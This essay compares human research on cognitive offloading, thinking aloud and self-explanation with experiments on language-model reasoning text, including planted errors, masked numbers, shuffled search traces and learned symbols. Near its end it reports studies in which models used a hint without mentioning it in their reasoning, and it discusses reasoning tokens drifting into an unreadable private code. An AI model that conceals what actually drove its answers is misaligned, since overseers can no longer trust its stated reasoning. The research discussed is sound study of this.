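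In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 students copy arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. The original and the copy were never visible together. A student could memorise several pictures at a time, or leave the information on the screen and keep going back to look. For half the students, each look at the original began with a two-second delay.

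Students without the delay looked 3.61 times per arrangement on average, compared with 2.31 times for the others. They finished in 49 seconds, compared with 55 for the others after subtracting the delays, and made no more mistakes. But they did worse on a surprise test at the end, putting 5.91 of the 12 pictures back in the right place, compared with 7.07 for students with the delay. The delay could have given people extra time to rehearse, but the number of looks statistically accounted for most of the difference in test scores.

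In a second experiment, students who knew that a memory test was coming looked back less often and remembered more. In a third, Grinschgl and colleagues forced some students to offload as much as possible. Those who knew about the test remembered almost as much as people who weren't forced to offload. Writing something down therefore doesn't stop a person from learning it, and people seem to remember less mainly because they stop trying to remember.

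*Let it go* describes similar results with word lists. Two groups wrote the words down and were tested without their notes. People who had expected to have their notes remembered fewer words than people who had never expected any help. Similarly, someone who writes down 1410 and relies on the page may not remember the number a minute later, which matters only if the page is lost.

### The state of a calculation

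In December 2025, Levy and colleagues argued that "scratchpad" is a misleading name for reasoning tokens because a scratchpad supplements a person's own memory, while tokens are the only thing that carries information from one of a model's passes to the next. They proposed thinking of the tokens as the state of a computation, meaning whatever a process needs to continue.

A state differs from a record of what happened. The number 1410 is enough for the final addition, but a reader can't tell from it whether the model added 1200 and 210 or subtracted 90 from 1500. A state can also have gaps. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that works out two Catalan numbers at a time and writes down only the second. For the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, it would write 1, 5, 42 and recompute the missing numbers whenever it needed them. Someone who read its output as an explanation would think it had skipped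 half the work.

The claim that only tokens carry information needs qualifying, because in practice the software also stores the lists of numbers that the layers calculated for earlier tokens, to avoid recalculating them. The model can use those lists when it processes later tokens, which is how DeepSeek V3 could use facts it had retrieved at filler dots. If the layers work out 240 at one token, 240 may be available at the next without appearing in the text. But the stored lists contain nothing the model could not recalculate from the tokens, and writing the number down also feeds it back into the first layer.

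A model's reasoning tokens have to keep the calculation going, and people would also like them to explain it. Levy and colleagues see a conflict between these purposes, since the most useful sequence might be repetitive or unreadable, and a tidy explanation might leave out something the next pass needs. But a private code might also take extra work for a model trained on ordinary language. Their argument is conceptual, so it can't settle how far real models use such a code.

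### More like paper than like rehearsal

Someone remembering 1410 by repeating "fourteen ten" has to keep repeating it, or at least attending to it, and may still lose it or mix up the digits. If they write it on paper, it stays unchanged while they do something else, and they can reread it. Reasoning tokens resemble paper in both respects, since a written 1410 stays in the input for every later pass. Producing 282 doesn't interfere with storing 1410 the way saying "two hundred and eighty-two" might interfere with repeating "fourteen ten".

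The record is also like paper in that somebody else can change it. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, tested this with 72 students. The students typed each list of about 20 spoken words into a computer file, then used the file to write out the list by hand. The file was accurate for the first three lists. On the fourth, an experimenter added an unrelated word to the file while the students counted backwards with the screen off.

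All 72 students copied out the extra word. When the experimenters told them that a word might have been added, 53% could pick it out if it was first in the list and 28% if it was in the middle. Copying the word doesn't prove that they believed the file, since 19 students wrote it down but rated their confidence that they had heard it at 0%. A second experiment gives better evidence of belief. Forty students took a memory test without their files, and 60% of them said the extra word had been on the list. They said the same of 66% of the words they really had heard.

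If someone changed 1410 to 1510 on a person's page, the person would probably arrive at 1792. They might also notice the change, either by remembering the original number or by checking 47 × 30. A model has no separate memory of producing 1410, but it can check the multiplication because the question is still in its input.

### Planting mistakes in a model's text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning text of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The texts were about four sentences long.

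In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find what share of the whole population owns at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and answered 7.2%. A second model then changed 24% to 20% in one sentence of the first model's text, and the first model continued from there. It arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The correct figure was still in the question, but the model used the wrong one from its own text, much as the students copied the extra word from their files.

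The size of this effect depended on the type of question. Lanham and colleagues averaged it over every position where the mistake could appear, using a scale on which 0 means that no answer changed, and got 0.52 for algebra problems and 0.07 for easy science questions. They found the same pattern when they cut the text short. The model's answers with the full text differed from its answers with no text on more than 60% of the algebra problems, but on less than 10% of the questions in three school science sets. The model could already answer 96% of the easy science questions without any reasoning text, so a written record could add little. On algebra, the text raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%.

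The television example fits both the content account and the storage account, because the planted mistake changed a number that the model needed later. Another of their tests checked whether the exact wording mattered. A language model that could not see the question paraphrased the beginning of each text, and the original model continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so the original model probably wasn't using its choice of words or punctuation as a private code for useful information. But a good paraphrase keeps both the numbers and the meaning, so the result can't show which of them the model needed.

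### Taking out the numbers

Masking the numbers while leaving the sentences comes closer to separating the two. When Wang and Reid did this in June 2026, the advantage of wordy over concise versions of the same reasoning grew. For Qwen3-4B on a set of simple word problems, it rose from half a point to 22.6 points. Masking turns a concise text such as "47 × 30 = 1410" into a row of placeholders, while a wordy one might still describe a shop that sold some boxes, each holding a certain number of pens. That description is content in the ordinary sense. Storage of intermediate results can't explain the wordy version's advantage, since neither masked version contained any.

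In a related experiment with six models, Wang and Reid padded concise texts to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant prose. The padded texts scored between 2.5 points below and 4.9 points above the originals. Texts of about 139 words that elaborated the reasoning scored 2 to 25 points above the padded ones.

When the numbers were visible, however, the explanation mattered less. Between 60% and 80% of the rewritten texts contained the correct answer, often because the rewriting model had worked it out again. Wang and Reid compared these texts with those without it, and in 29 of 32 comparisons the wordy version had a larger advantage when the answer was missing. If the answer is already there, the model can copy it regardless of the surrounding sentences. This supports the view that the text matters as storage more than for its content, but only in the least interesting case, where nothing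 remains to be calculated.

The masked texts are also unlike anything a model normally reads, as Wang and Reid point out, so the 22.6 points are probably an overestimate of how much prose contributes. It seems that models use stored results when they have them and can fall back on the described relationships when they don't.

### Search records from the wrong maze

All these experiments changed the reasoning text of models that had learned from ordinary language. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training examples paired each maze with reasoning that had nothing to do with it.

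The reasoning came from A*, a standard search algorithm. It repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

$$f = g + h,$$

where $g$ is the number of steps from the start to that cell and $h$ is the distance from there to the goal if there were no walls. Each line of the record names a cell and gives both numbers. "Create 3 4 c5 c12", for example, means that the algorithm has reached the cell at column 3, row 4, which is five steps from the start and at least 12 from the goal. Because the format is so strict, a program can check every line, which nobody can do with ordinary prose.

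Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on 500,000 mazes with their correct paths, and a second on the same data with a record of the search placed between each maze and its path. For a third model, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. On new mazes of the same type, the model trained without records found a valid path 10.0% of the time, the model trained with matching records 79.9%, and the model trained with shuffled records 83.3%. On a different type of maze, which had open areas and loops, the advantage of shuffled records over matching ones was much larger, at 89.1% to 56.2%.

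The third model never produced a valid search record for the maze it was given. Its training gave it no reason to put anything about that maze into the record, so its success fits neither the content account nor the storage account. Models also do not become more likely to write correct records as they get better at the task. Valmeekam and colleagues took the model trained on correct records from open mazes and trained it further, rewarding only correct paths. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

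The computation account could explain the benefit, since a long record gives the layers many more positions at which to work on the maze. But the benefit may also have come from training. A search through the wrong maze still shows which cells are next to each other and how distances add up, and the model trained only on paths had no such records to learn from. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could train the third model on the shuffled records and then make it give the path without first writing a record.

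The maze task also makes it easy to do without stored results, because the answer is a path of many moves and the model records its progress as it writes each one. The answer to 47 × 36, by contrast, is only four digits long and doesn't contain the intermediate results 1410 and 282. In a smaller set of 50,000 mazes, shuffling a few of the records lowered accuracy, while shuffling all of them brought it back to the original level or higher. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model may learn to rely on records that are only sometimes useful and then go wrong when they aren't, but it can learn to ignore records that are always useless.

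They report largely similar results after giving the same kinds of maze training to Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from ordinary text. So models can learn to do well with irrelevant records, but this doesn't show that they treat their own arithmetic as irrelevant. In the television example, the wrong percentage led to the wrong answer.

### Symbols that belong to no language

A more direct test of the storage account replaces the words with symbols that have no prior meaning and lets the model learn how to use them. In April 2026, *Thinking Without Words* reported such a test with 64 new symbols and at most 128 symbols per question, counting repeats.

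Training began with sequences containing a question, a worked solution in words, a string of new symbols and the answer. The symbol positions could draw on the worked solution but the answer positions could not, so anything useful in the solution had to reach the answer through the symbols. Next, the model learned to produce symbols from the question alone. Finally, the researchers rewarded it for good answers, which let it try out different sequences of symbols.

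The table compares several ways of training Qwen3-8B, tested on 500 competition-style mathematics problems. The token counts include both the reasoning and the answer.

| Training | Correct (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 85.8 | 394 |
| Repeated pause token | 78.6 | 142 |
| Written steps, removed little by little | 88.6 | 169 |
| Written reasoning, then rewards | 92.6 | 1,671 |
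| New symbols, before rewards | 88.0 | 173 |
| New symbols, then rewards | 90.8 | 144 |

The symbols came within two points of written reasoning with less than a tenth of the tokens, so most of this performance evidently doesn't depend on readable meaning. The contribution of the symbols themselves is less clear. Before the model was trained with rewards, using symbols was only 2.2 points better than training on answers alone, and the rewards improved the model's answers as well as its symbols. The model that gradually stopped writing its steps did about as well with no symbols at all, so some of the computation probably moved into the layers.

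The reduction in tokens was smaller on harder problems. On questions from a demanding school competition, the model with symbols used an average of 3,438 tokens and got 24.4% right, compared with 9,343 tokens and 25.6% for written reasoning. At most 128 of the 3,438 tokens could be symbols, so nearly all of them must have been ordinary text in the answer, where the model could still work in words.

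When the researchers shuffled the symbols to test whether their order mattered, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.8%. Shuffling the written reasoning, in larger pieces, lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 81.6%. The symbols may form a kind of language in which order carries information about the problem. Or a model may simply do badly with a sequence it isn't used to, since DeepSeek V3 also did worse when its filler numbers were out of order, although those numbers had nothing to do with the question.

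A more informative test would be to give the model the symbols it had produced for a different question. If its answer moved towards the answer to that other question, the symbols would be carrying information about the problem, which would be strong evidence that storage can work without readable words. But a symbol might stand for a result such as 1410 or for a plan such as "split 36 into 30 and 6", so researchers would have to work out what the symbols stood for before they could say that the model was only storing results.

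## Thinking aloud and explaining: when speech changes performance

Someone who has to talk while calculating may calculate differently, even though speech, unlike a written note, leaves nothing to look at. Psychologists call this change reactivity. It matters because they use think-aloud protocols to learn how people ordinarily solve problems, and a protocol can't show this if talking has changed how the person solves them. Experiments on reactivity also bear on how words help thinking, because some asked people to voice their thoughts and others asked people to explain them.

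### Three levels of verbalisation

According to Ericsson and Simon, people who think aloud voice the contents of their short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at a time. While someone multiplies 17 by 45, those items might include "7", "times", the carried 3 and the partial product 315. Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalisation by how much work a person must do between having something in mind and saying it.

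| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voices thoughts that are already in words | Saying "three fifteen" during a multiplication | None |
| 2 | Finds words for something non-verbal that is already in mind | Naming a shape while comparing pictures | Slower, but the same steps and answers |
| 3 | Selects, explains or justifies thoughts | Giving a reason for each move in a puzzle | The steps and answers may change |

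On this model, only Level 3 should change what people do. Someone who already has the words "three fifteen" in mind can say them without further attention. Finding words for a shape takes a moment, but the shape was already in mind. Someone explaining a move may have to work out a reason they didn't have in mind. That reason then takes up space in short-term memory, where it can influence the next move or push out something else, so performance could get better or worse.

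An instruction can require Level 3 work even if it doesn't ask "why". For example, drivers who have to report every hazard they notice must keep checking whether what they see counts as one. Most adults add 3 and 4 by retrieving 7 from memory, with no steps in between, so asking how they did it makes them infer an answer.

The experiments that Ericsson and Simon reviewed in 1980 mostly fitted the model. In a 1973 study by Karpf, people saw pairs of letters that differed in size, colour, border and other ways, and had to work out which feature identified the correct letter. The 40 people who thought aloud solved as many problems as the 20 who stayed silent but took about 50% longer, as the model predicts when people have to find words for what they see. In an earlier study of mental multiplication, where the thoughts were presumably already in words, one person did a wide range of problems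 just as fast when thinking aloud as in silence.

In a follow-up to the multiplication study, two fast and well-practised people voiced only the problem and the intermediate results, and reported that saying everything interfered with retrieving information. In a sliding-tile puzzle, people who thought aloud used more moves on the first several problems than people who worked silently, perhaps because they planned less. But the silent group typed its moves into a computer, while the other group told them to an experimenter, so thinking aloud may not have caused the difference.

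### An average near zero

In a 2011 meta-analysis, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. On average, thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. Both kinds of speech tended to slow people down.

This is good evidence for the model's main distinction, but an average near zero can hide real effects in opposite directions. For example, the gain with gambles and the loss in addition that Russo and colleagues found would largely cancel out. In their review, *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, Double and Birney (2019) accept that plain thinking aloud is unlikely to change performance on average, but point to signs that its effect depends on the task.

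Russo and colleagues chose their tasks to test Ericsson and Simon's predictions. Thinking aloud should not have changed how well people solved anagrams or chose between gambles, because they could do both in words. It was more likely to affect adding three three-digit numbers, since people had to remember partial results while they talked. The same was true of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern, because they would have to turn pictures into words. People did do worse at addition when they thought aloud, but their accuracy on Raven's did not change reliably, and the large improvement was in the gambles, where Ericsson and Simon's model predicted no change.

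A typical pair of gambles offered a 32% chance of winning $6.90 or a 54% chance of winning $4.30. These are worth about $2.21 and $2.32 on average, so choosing the better one takes fairly careful multiplication. Russo and colleagues suggest that thinking aloud may have improved choices because people with an experimenter listening did the multiplication properly instead of settling for a rough comparison. Hearing their own partial results may also have helped people remember them. People who thought aloud also took longer, 41.2 seconds compared with 33.8. On anagrams they took 20.4 seconds compared with 14.2 and were no more accurate, so extra time didn't always help.

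In other conditions of the same experiment, people solved each problem silently and reported their thoughts immediately afterwards. Their accuracy mostly shifted in the same direction as it did for people who talked throughout. Talking can't disturb a calculation that has already finished, so some of the change must have come from expecting to report. People who knew they would have to report may have worked more carefully, or tried to memorise their steps and had less memory left for the sum. This complicates the explanation that the sound of speech disturbed the running total in the addition task. The groups were also small. For each task, six students thought aloud and six others worked in silence, so although each solved 45 problems, differences between the students could explain some of the difference in accuracy.

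### Older adults and line graphs

Older adults are a larger exception. In *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, Fox and Charness (2010) found that older adults scored the equivalent of about 11 IQ points higher on Raven's when they thought aloud. Fox and Charness got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 30 people whose average age was 73. Younger adults did not improve, which agrees with Russo and colleagues' results with students. Thinking aloud did not help the older adults with mental multiplication, learning pairs of words or comparing pictures of cubes. Fox and Charness tested whether talking helped the older adults ignore irrelevant information but found no evidence that it did, so the cause remains unknown.

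Thinking aloud seems to have made another visual task harder. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, asked 60 psychology students at the University of Huddersfield to interpret six line graphs, one of which showed how maize yield depended on both planting density and nitrogen level. One group studied each graph silently for as long as they liked and then told the experimenter what they had understood. A second group thought aloud in front of the experimenter, a third did so alone, and a fourth thought aloud and then gave a summary.

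The silent group interpreted more graphs correctly than any other group. Ali and Peebles consider this definitive evidence that talking impaired performance, because the other two groups seemed to rule out the experimenter's presence and the effort of explaining a graph to someone as causes. But each group had only 15 students, and the only significant difference they report in their follow-up tests is between the silent group and the group that thought aloud in front of the experimenter.

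The scoring may also have favoured students who worked silently. A graph counted as wrong if a student made incorrect statements and didn't later correct them. A silent reader could misread a graph, notice the mistake and describe only the final interpretation, while a student thinking aloud might say the wrong thing and then change their mind without withdrawing it. The group that gave summaries had another chance to correct such remarks and did slightly better than the other two talking groups, but the difference was too small to show whether the scoring mattered.

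Asking people about their thinking can change how well they perform even if they say nothing about the problem. In earlier experiments, Double and Birney found that people did better on Raven's, without taking longer, when they rated their confidence after each item. Among older adults, the ratings improved performance in those who were confident in their reasoning and worsened it in those who weren't. The same difference appeared when people rated their confidence about something irrelevant, such as whether two squares were the same colour, but not when the question left out the word "confident". These ratings contain no plan or partial result, so they probably affected performance by reminding people what they thought of their own ability. Some effects of thinking aloud may have a similar cause.

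### What the silent group is doing

Words may still matter to thinking even though the average effect of thinking aloud is nearly zero. Someone adding in silence can say "carry the 1" inwardly at the same point in the sum as someone thinking aloud. If both get the right answer, the experiment has shown that saying the words aloud added nothing, but both people may have relied on the words.

The comparison therefore tests whether saying the words aloud helps, not whether verbal thought does. The null result is consistent with all the accounts of how words work. If the meaning of "carry the 1" helps, it helps just as much when the words are silent. If the words store the digit or bring extra processing with them, the silent group benefits too. And if inner speech only describes a process that would have run without it, saying the description aloud shouldn't matter either.

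Separating voicing from verbal thought takes more conditions, which psychologists could borrow from their experiments on articulatory suppression. People would do the same task while thinking aloud, in silence, while repeating "the", and while tapping a foot. If $P$ is the percentage of correct answers, then

$$V = P_{\text{aloud}} - P_{\text{silent}}, \qquad I = P_{\text{tap}} - P_{\text{the}},$$

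where $V$ is the effect of voicing and $I$ is the harm done by blocking inner speech, over and above the distraction of a second task. Suppose that people score 80% both aloud and in silence, 78% while tapping and 60% while repeating "the". Voicing would then have no effect, but blocking inner speech would cost 18 points.

A model that answers directly has no counterpart to the inner speech of a person working silently. So the near-zero average effect of thinking aloud on people's performance is no reason to expect reasoning text to make little difference to models. The average also doesn't show whether what people say is accurate, because a person can leave out or misdescribe most of a thought without doing the task any worse.

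### A reason for every move

Explaining does change performance, and one of the earliest demonstrations used the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so two disks take 3 moves, five take 31 and six take 63.

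In 1962 Gagné and Smith trained people on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with two to five disks and then tested them with six. People who had to state a reason for each move during training used fewer moves in training than the others, and they needed fewer moves and less time on the test. Gagné and Smith also told some people to look for a general principle behind the puzzles, but this did not affect their test results.

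The experimenters thought that people who gave reasons had spent longer on each training move, but they did not record the times. The benefit could have come from the extra time, from hearing the reasons or from thinking of them. Wilder and Harvey separated these possibilities in 1971. One group stated its reasons aloud, another had firm instructions to state them silently, and a third did neither. The two groups that gave reasons did equally well, and both made fewer moves than the third. All three groups took about the same time in training and on the test.

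Having to produce a reason therefore improved performance, and neither speaking aloud nor extra time was necessary. People who gave silent reasons improved as much as those who spoke, which also confirms that silence doesn't remove verbal thought from an experiment.

Making fewer moves doesn't mean that people did less work, because someone who has to justify a move may try out several in imagination before touching a disk, and only the real move is counted. In another puzzle, which involved setting switches, simply telling people to think reduced the number of attempts but increased the time they took. In Wilder and Harvey's experiment the number of moves fell while the total time stayed the same, so people must have spent longer on each move. They may have replaced quick trial and error with planning, a change in method that Ericsson and Simon's model predicts.

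### Explaining to oneself

Since 1989 the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues have studied how people learn by explaining. They found that the students who learned most from worked examples in a textbook were those who explained the steps to themselves, for instance by relating a step to a general principle or working out when it would apply. They called this self-explanation. The finding didn't show that explaining caused the learning, since more capable students might explain more.

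In a 1994 study, some students explained each line of a text about blood circulation after reading it, while others read the text twice. If the text mentions a wall between the two sides of the heart, for example, a student might add that it keeps blood going to the lungs from mixing with blood that has just come back, even if the text never said so. The students who explained understood the material better than those who reread it, and those who explained more understood more. But the explainers also spent about twice as long on the text as the rereaders.

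Time is the nearest human equivalent of the number of tokens in a model's reasoning text. Wang and Reid compared elaborated reasoning with irrelevant prose of similar length and found that the irrelevant prose had little effect. With people, experimenters can at least give those who explain and those who don't the same amount of time. If explaining helps only because it takes longer, the benefit should then disappear.

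Bisra and colleagues examined this in a meta-analysis in 2018, with 69 comparisons and 5,917 participants. They measured the benefit as the difference between the groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

$$g \approx \frac{M_E - M_C}{s},$$

where $M_E$ is the average score of the people who explained, $M_C$ is the average of the comparison group, and $s$ is the standard deviation. The overall result was $g = 0.55$. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who explained did better than about 71% of the comparison group. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists the results separately according to how long the groups took.

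| Time spent | Benefit of explaining ($g$) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Longer for people who explained | 0.72 | 16 |
| Equal | 0.41 | 5 |
| Longer for the comparison group | 0.35 | 1 |
| Not reported | 0.51 | 47 |

Explaining still helped when both groups took equally long ($g = 0.41$). The benefit was smaller than when the people who explained had more time, which is consistent with extra time accounting for part of it, but the differences between the rows were not statistically significant. The second row has only five comparisons, too few to tell how much of the benefit came from extra time. A bigger problem is that 47 of the 69 comparisons had no information on whether the groups took equally long, even though extra time is the most obvious alternative explanation.

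### Equal minutes, unequal work

Students who spend the same amount of time on a page don't necessarily do the same amount of thinking. A student who rereads it for ten minutes may drift off, while one who has to explain it must keep thinking about it. A defender of the computation account could therefore argue that explaining fits more processing into the same ten minutes.

Comparisons with other active ways of studying reduce this problem. *Self-explanation is a powerful learning technique* (Jarrett, 2018) lists these as including taking notes, summarising, solving more problems and thinking out loud without the reflection that explaining involves. The benefit of explaining was $g = 0.30$ in seven comparisons with other techniques, and 0.67 when the comparison group had no additional explanation. So a good part of the usual benefit may come from doing something demanding with the material,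 and a smaller part from explaining in particular.

Across six comparisons, learners who explained the material to themselves did better, by $g = 0.35$, than learners who received a ready-made explanation from a teacher or a text, although the ready-made explanation was presumably more accurate and complete. This is hard to explain if explanations help only through their content. Producing an explanation may itself be useful. Or learners may be better placed than a teacher to explain what they personally find confusing, in which case content still matters but has to fit the learner.

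The benefit also varied significantly with what people had to explain. It was 0.87 in studies whose prompts Clearing House Unterricht classes as "conceptualize", 0.68 where people had to explain and 0.42 where they had to justify something. Where they had to judge their own understanding, it was only 0.19, based on three comparisons, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. These figures come from different studies with different materials, so the type of prompt may not have caused the differences. Still, talking about one's own thinking does not seem interchangeable with talking about the subject.

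*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found that self-explanation led to small to moderate improvements on immediate tests, both in understanding and in the ability to carry out a procedure. The improvements were larger when students had help in producing good explanations. That favours the content account, since the help improves what students say, though it may also make them work harder. The paper found much less evidence that the benefits lasted or appeared in ordinary classrooms.

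### When explaining hides the exceptions

In the result that is hardest for a pure computation account, explaining made people learn less. Williams and Lombrozo had proposed in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010) that people who explain something look for a general pattern that it fits. If so, explaining should help when there is a pattern to find, but could do harm when the pattern has exceptions.

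Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), tested that prediction with 240 people, who learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories called Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had a unique colour, a feature that suggested a climate, such as "drives on glaciers" for a Dax or "drives in jungles" for a Kez, and three irrelevant features. People could sort the vehicles by learning that Daxes were for cold places and Kezes for warm ones, or by memorising all ten colours.

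For half the people, the climate pattern always predicted the category. For the others, it was wrong for two vehicles in every round of ten, and these exceptions changed from round to round, so people could get a perfect score only by using the colours. After each guess, everybody saw the right answer and had seven seconds to study the vehicle. During that time, half the people had to explain aloud why it might belong to its category, and half had to say whatever they were thinking. They continued until they had sorted all ten correctly or completed 15 rounds.

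When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the people who explained never had a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern had no exceptions, those who explained seemed to learn slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance. In later tests, the people who explained were better than those who thought aloud at classifying the climate features but worse at classifying the colours, whether or not their pattern had exceptions.

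Explaining made people worse at remembering that the red vehicle was a Dax, which should not have happened if it helped simply by adding effort or processing. It seems to have directed their attention towards the pattern, leaving less of the seven seconds for the colours. This fits the content account's prediction that apt words help and misleading ones do harm. A computer error destroyed almost all the recordings, so nobody could check how much the people who thought aloud had also been explaining, or whether those who explained kept talking about climate after it had proved unhelpful.

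A second experiment, with 164 people, used a less artificial subject. Participants had to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity and which rarely did. They could rely on patterns in age and personality, or remember each person by name and face. In each of five rounds, they had ten seconds to study each individual after seeing the answer. One group had to explain during those ten seconds, while the comparison group did not but expected to explain later. Explaining made no difference when the patterns were reliable, but led to more mistakes when they had exceptions.

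Williams and colleagues describe similar trade-offs in earlier studies. In one, people who explained the solutions to riddle-like problems solved new problems of the same kind better than people who memorised the solutions, but they remembered the original examples less well. In another, prompting students to explain the concepts behind a topic improved their understanding of those concepts but made them worse at carrying out the procedures.

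## Whether a model's reasoning text resembles a think-aloud report

Psychologists check a think-aloud protocol for reactivity and also for accuracy, that is, whether it describes the thinking that led to the answer. Both checks also apply to a model's reasoning text.

### Models that show their working anyway

Researchers test whether writing out reasoning changes a model's answers by comparing them with answers the model gives directly. But models tend to reason in writing even when they are meant to answer directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons and found that nothing prevented this in 16 of them.

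They then obtained direct answers in two ways. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they also wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let it add at most 16 tokens. One problem was to find the number you multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. In its requested answer, a Qwen model first explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, then gave 3/2. In its forced answer, it wrote 10 × 3/2, which was wrong.

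On mathematics problems, 29 open-weight models wrote answers longer than 16 tokens a third of the time, even when the instructions forbade showing any working "under any circumstances". With the ordinary request, about two-thirds of answers this long included a step towards the solution, and most of the others only added text such as a restatement of the question.

The most accurate of the 36 models in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, telling it to think step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers, but by 16.0 points over its forced ones. Its requested answers were long for 79% of the problems, which explains most of the difference. Let $C$ be the accuracy with reasoning text, $F$ the accuracy of forced answers and $w$ the share of requested answers that are long.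 If long answers are as accurate as those with reasoning text, and short ones are as accurate as forced ones, then the accuracy of requested answers is

$$R = wC + (1-w)F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C - R = (1-w)(C-F).$$

For Qwen4-Max, this predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, which is close to 2.7.

The same equation describes a think-aloud experiment in which the silent group still uses inner speech. Suppose that talking through a sum, silently or aloud, adds 20 points to accuracy, and that people who work in silence talk themselves through 95% of the sums. Thinking aloud would then seem to add only one point. Ariel and colleagues compare the problem to a trial whose control group also gets the treatment. Researchers can at least measure the length of a model's answers, which psychologists can't do for inner speech.

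Forcing a model to answer without writing out its reasoning is a little like making a person repeat "the" to block inner speech, because either may also disturb performance in other ways. Ariel and colleagues warn that starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change some models' answers. In competition mathematics, the disturbance seems to have been small on average. When models answered a request briefly without being forced to, they were right 24.3% of the time, and their forced answers to the same questions were right 27.9% of the time.

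Whether direct answers are requested or forced can also change which models seem to benefit from reasoning text. Ariel and colleagues compared pairs of models by their gains on competition mathematics, and switching from requested to forced answers reversed which model gained more in about one pair in five. They also found that larger models benefited more in seven of eight model series with requested answers, but in only four with forced ones. The problem is becoming harder to avoid because three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models.

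Writing reasoning text changes models' answers to mathematics problems, sometimes by a lot, while thinking aloud has almost no average effect on people. The effect on models depends on the task. The median gain was only 0.7 points on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

### Why people chose the stockings on the right

The best-known doubts about the accuracy of people's reports come from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). One of its examples is an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier set one cord swinging as if by accident. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. When Maier asked how they had got the idea, fewer than a third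 mentioned the swinging cord, and then only after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said that it had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

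Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a response often judge what would plausibly have caused it, rather than consulting any memory of their thinking. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had women read a job applicant's file that varied in details such as the applicant's looks and whether she had spilled coffee. The women rated the applicant and said how each detail had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how each detail would influence the ratings.

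For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports correlated 0.94 with the true influences, but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For how much they liked the applicant, the women's reports correlated −0.31 with the true influences and 0.89 with the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but knew of no experimental programme that continued it.

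Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these experimenters had asked the wrong questions, or asked them too late. One experimenter asked people why they had taken more electric shock than average. They could not answer that from memory, because they had not compared themselves with the others while taking the shocks. Ericsson and Simon also pointed out that everyone who described solving Maier's problem in more than one step reported the hint. The people who did not report it said the solution had come to them all at once, so they may have had no intermediate thoughts to remember.

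Reports people give during a task are much more consistent with what they do. In one experiment, people stated a rule each time they sorted a card, and the experimenters claimed the rules did not match the sorting. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

The two sides also agree that people can often report the intermediate results of their thinking, which matters for models. But Nisbett and Wilson warn against mistaking these results for the process. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. This did not explain how he had remembered his uncle's surname. Similarly, someone who says "one forty four" while multiplying 24 by 36 gives good evidence that they had 144 in mind, but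 little evidence of how they got it.

### A professor thinks the answer is C

Researchers test models much as Maier tested people. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, see whether the model changes its answer to match, and check whether it mentions the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) cites Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) among the studies in which models used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning text.

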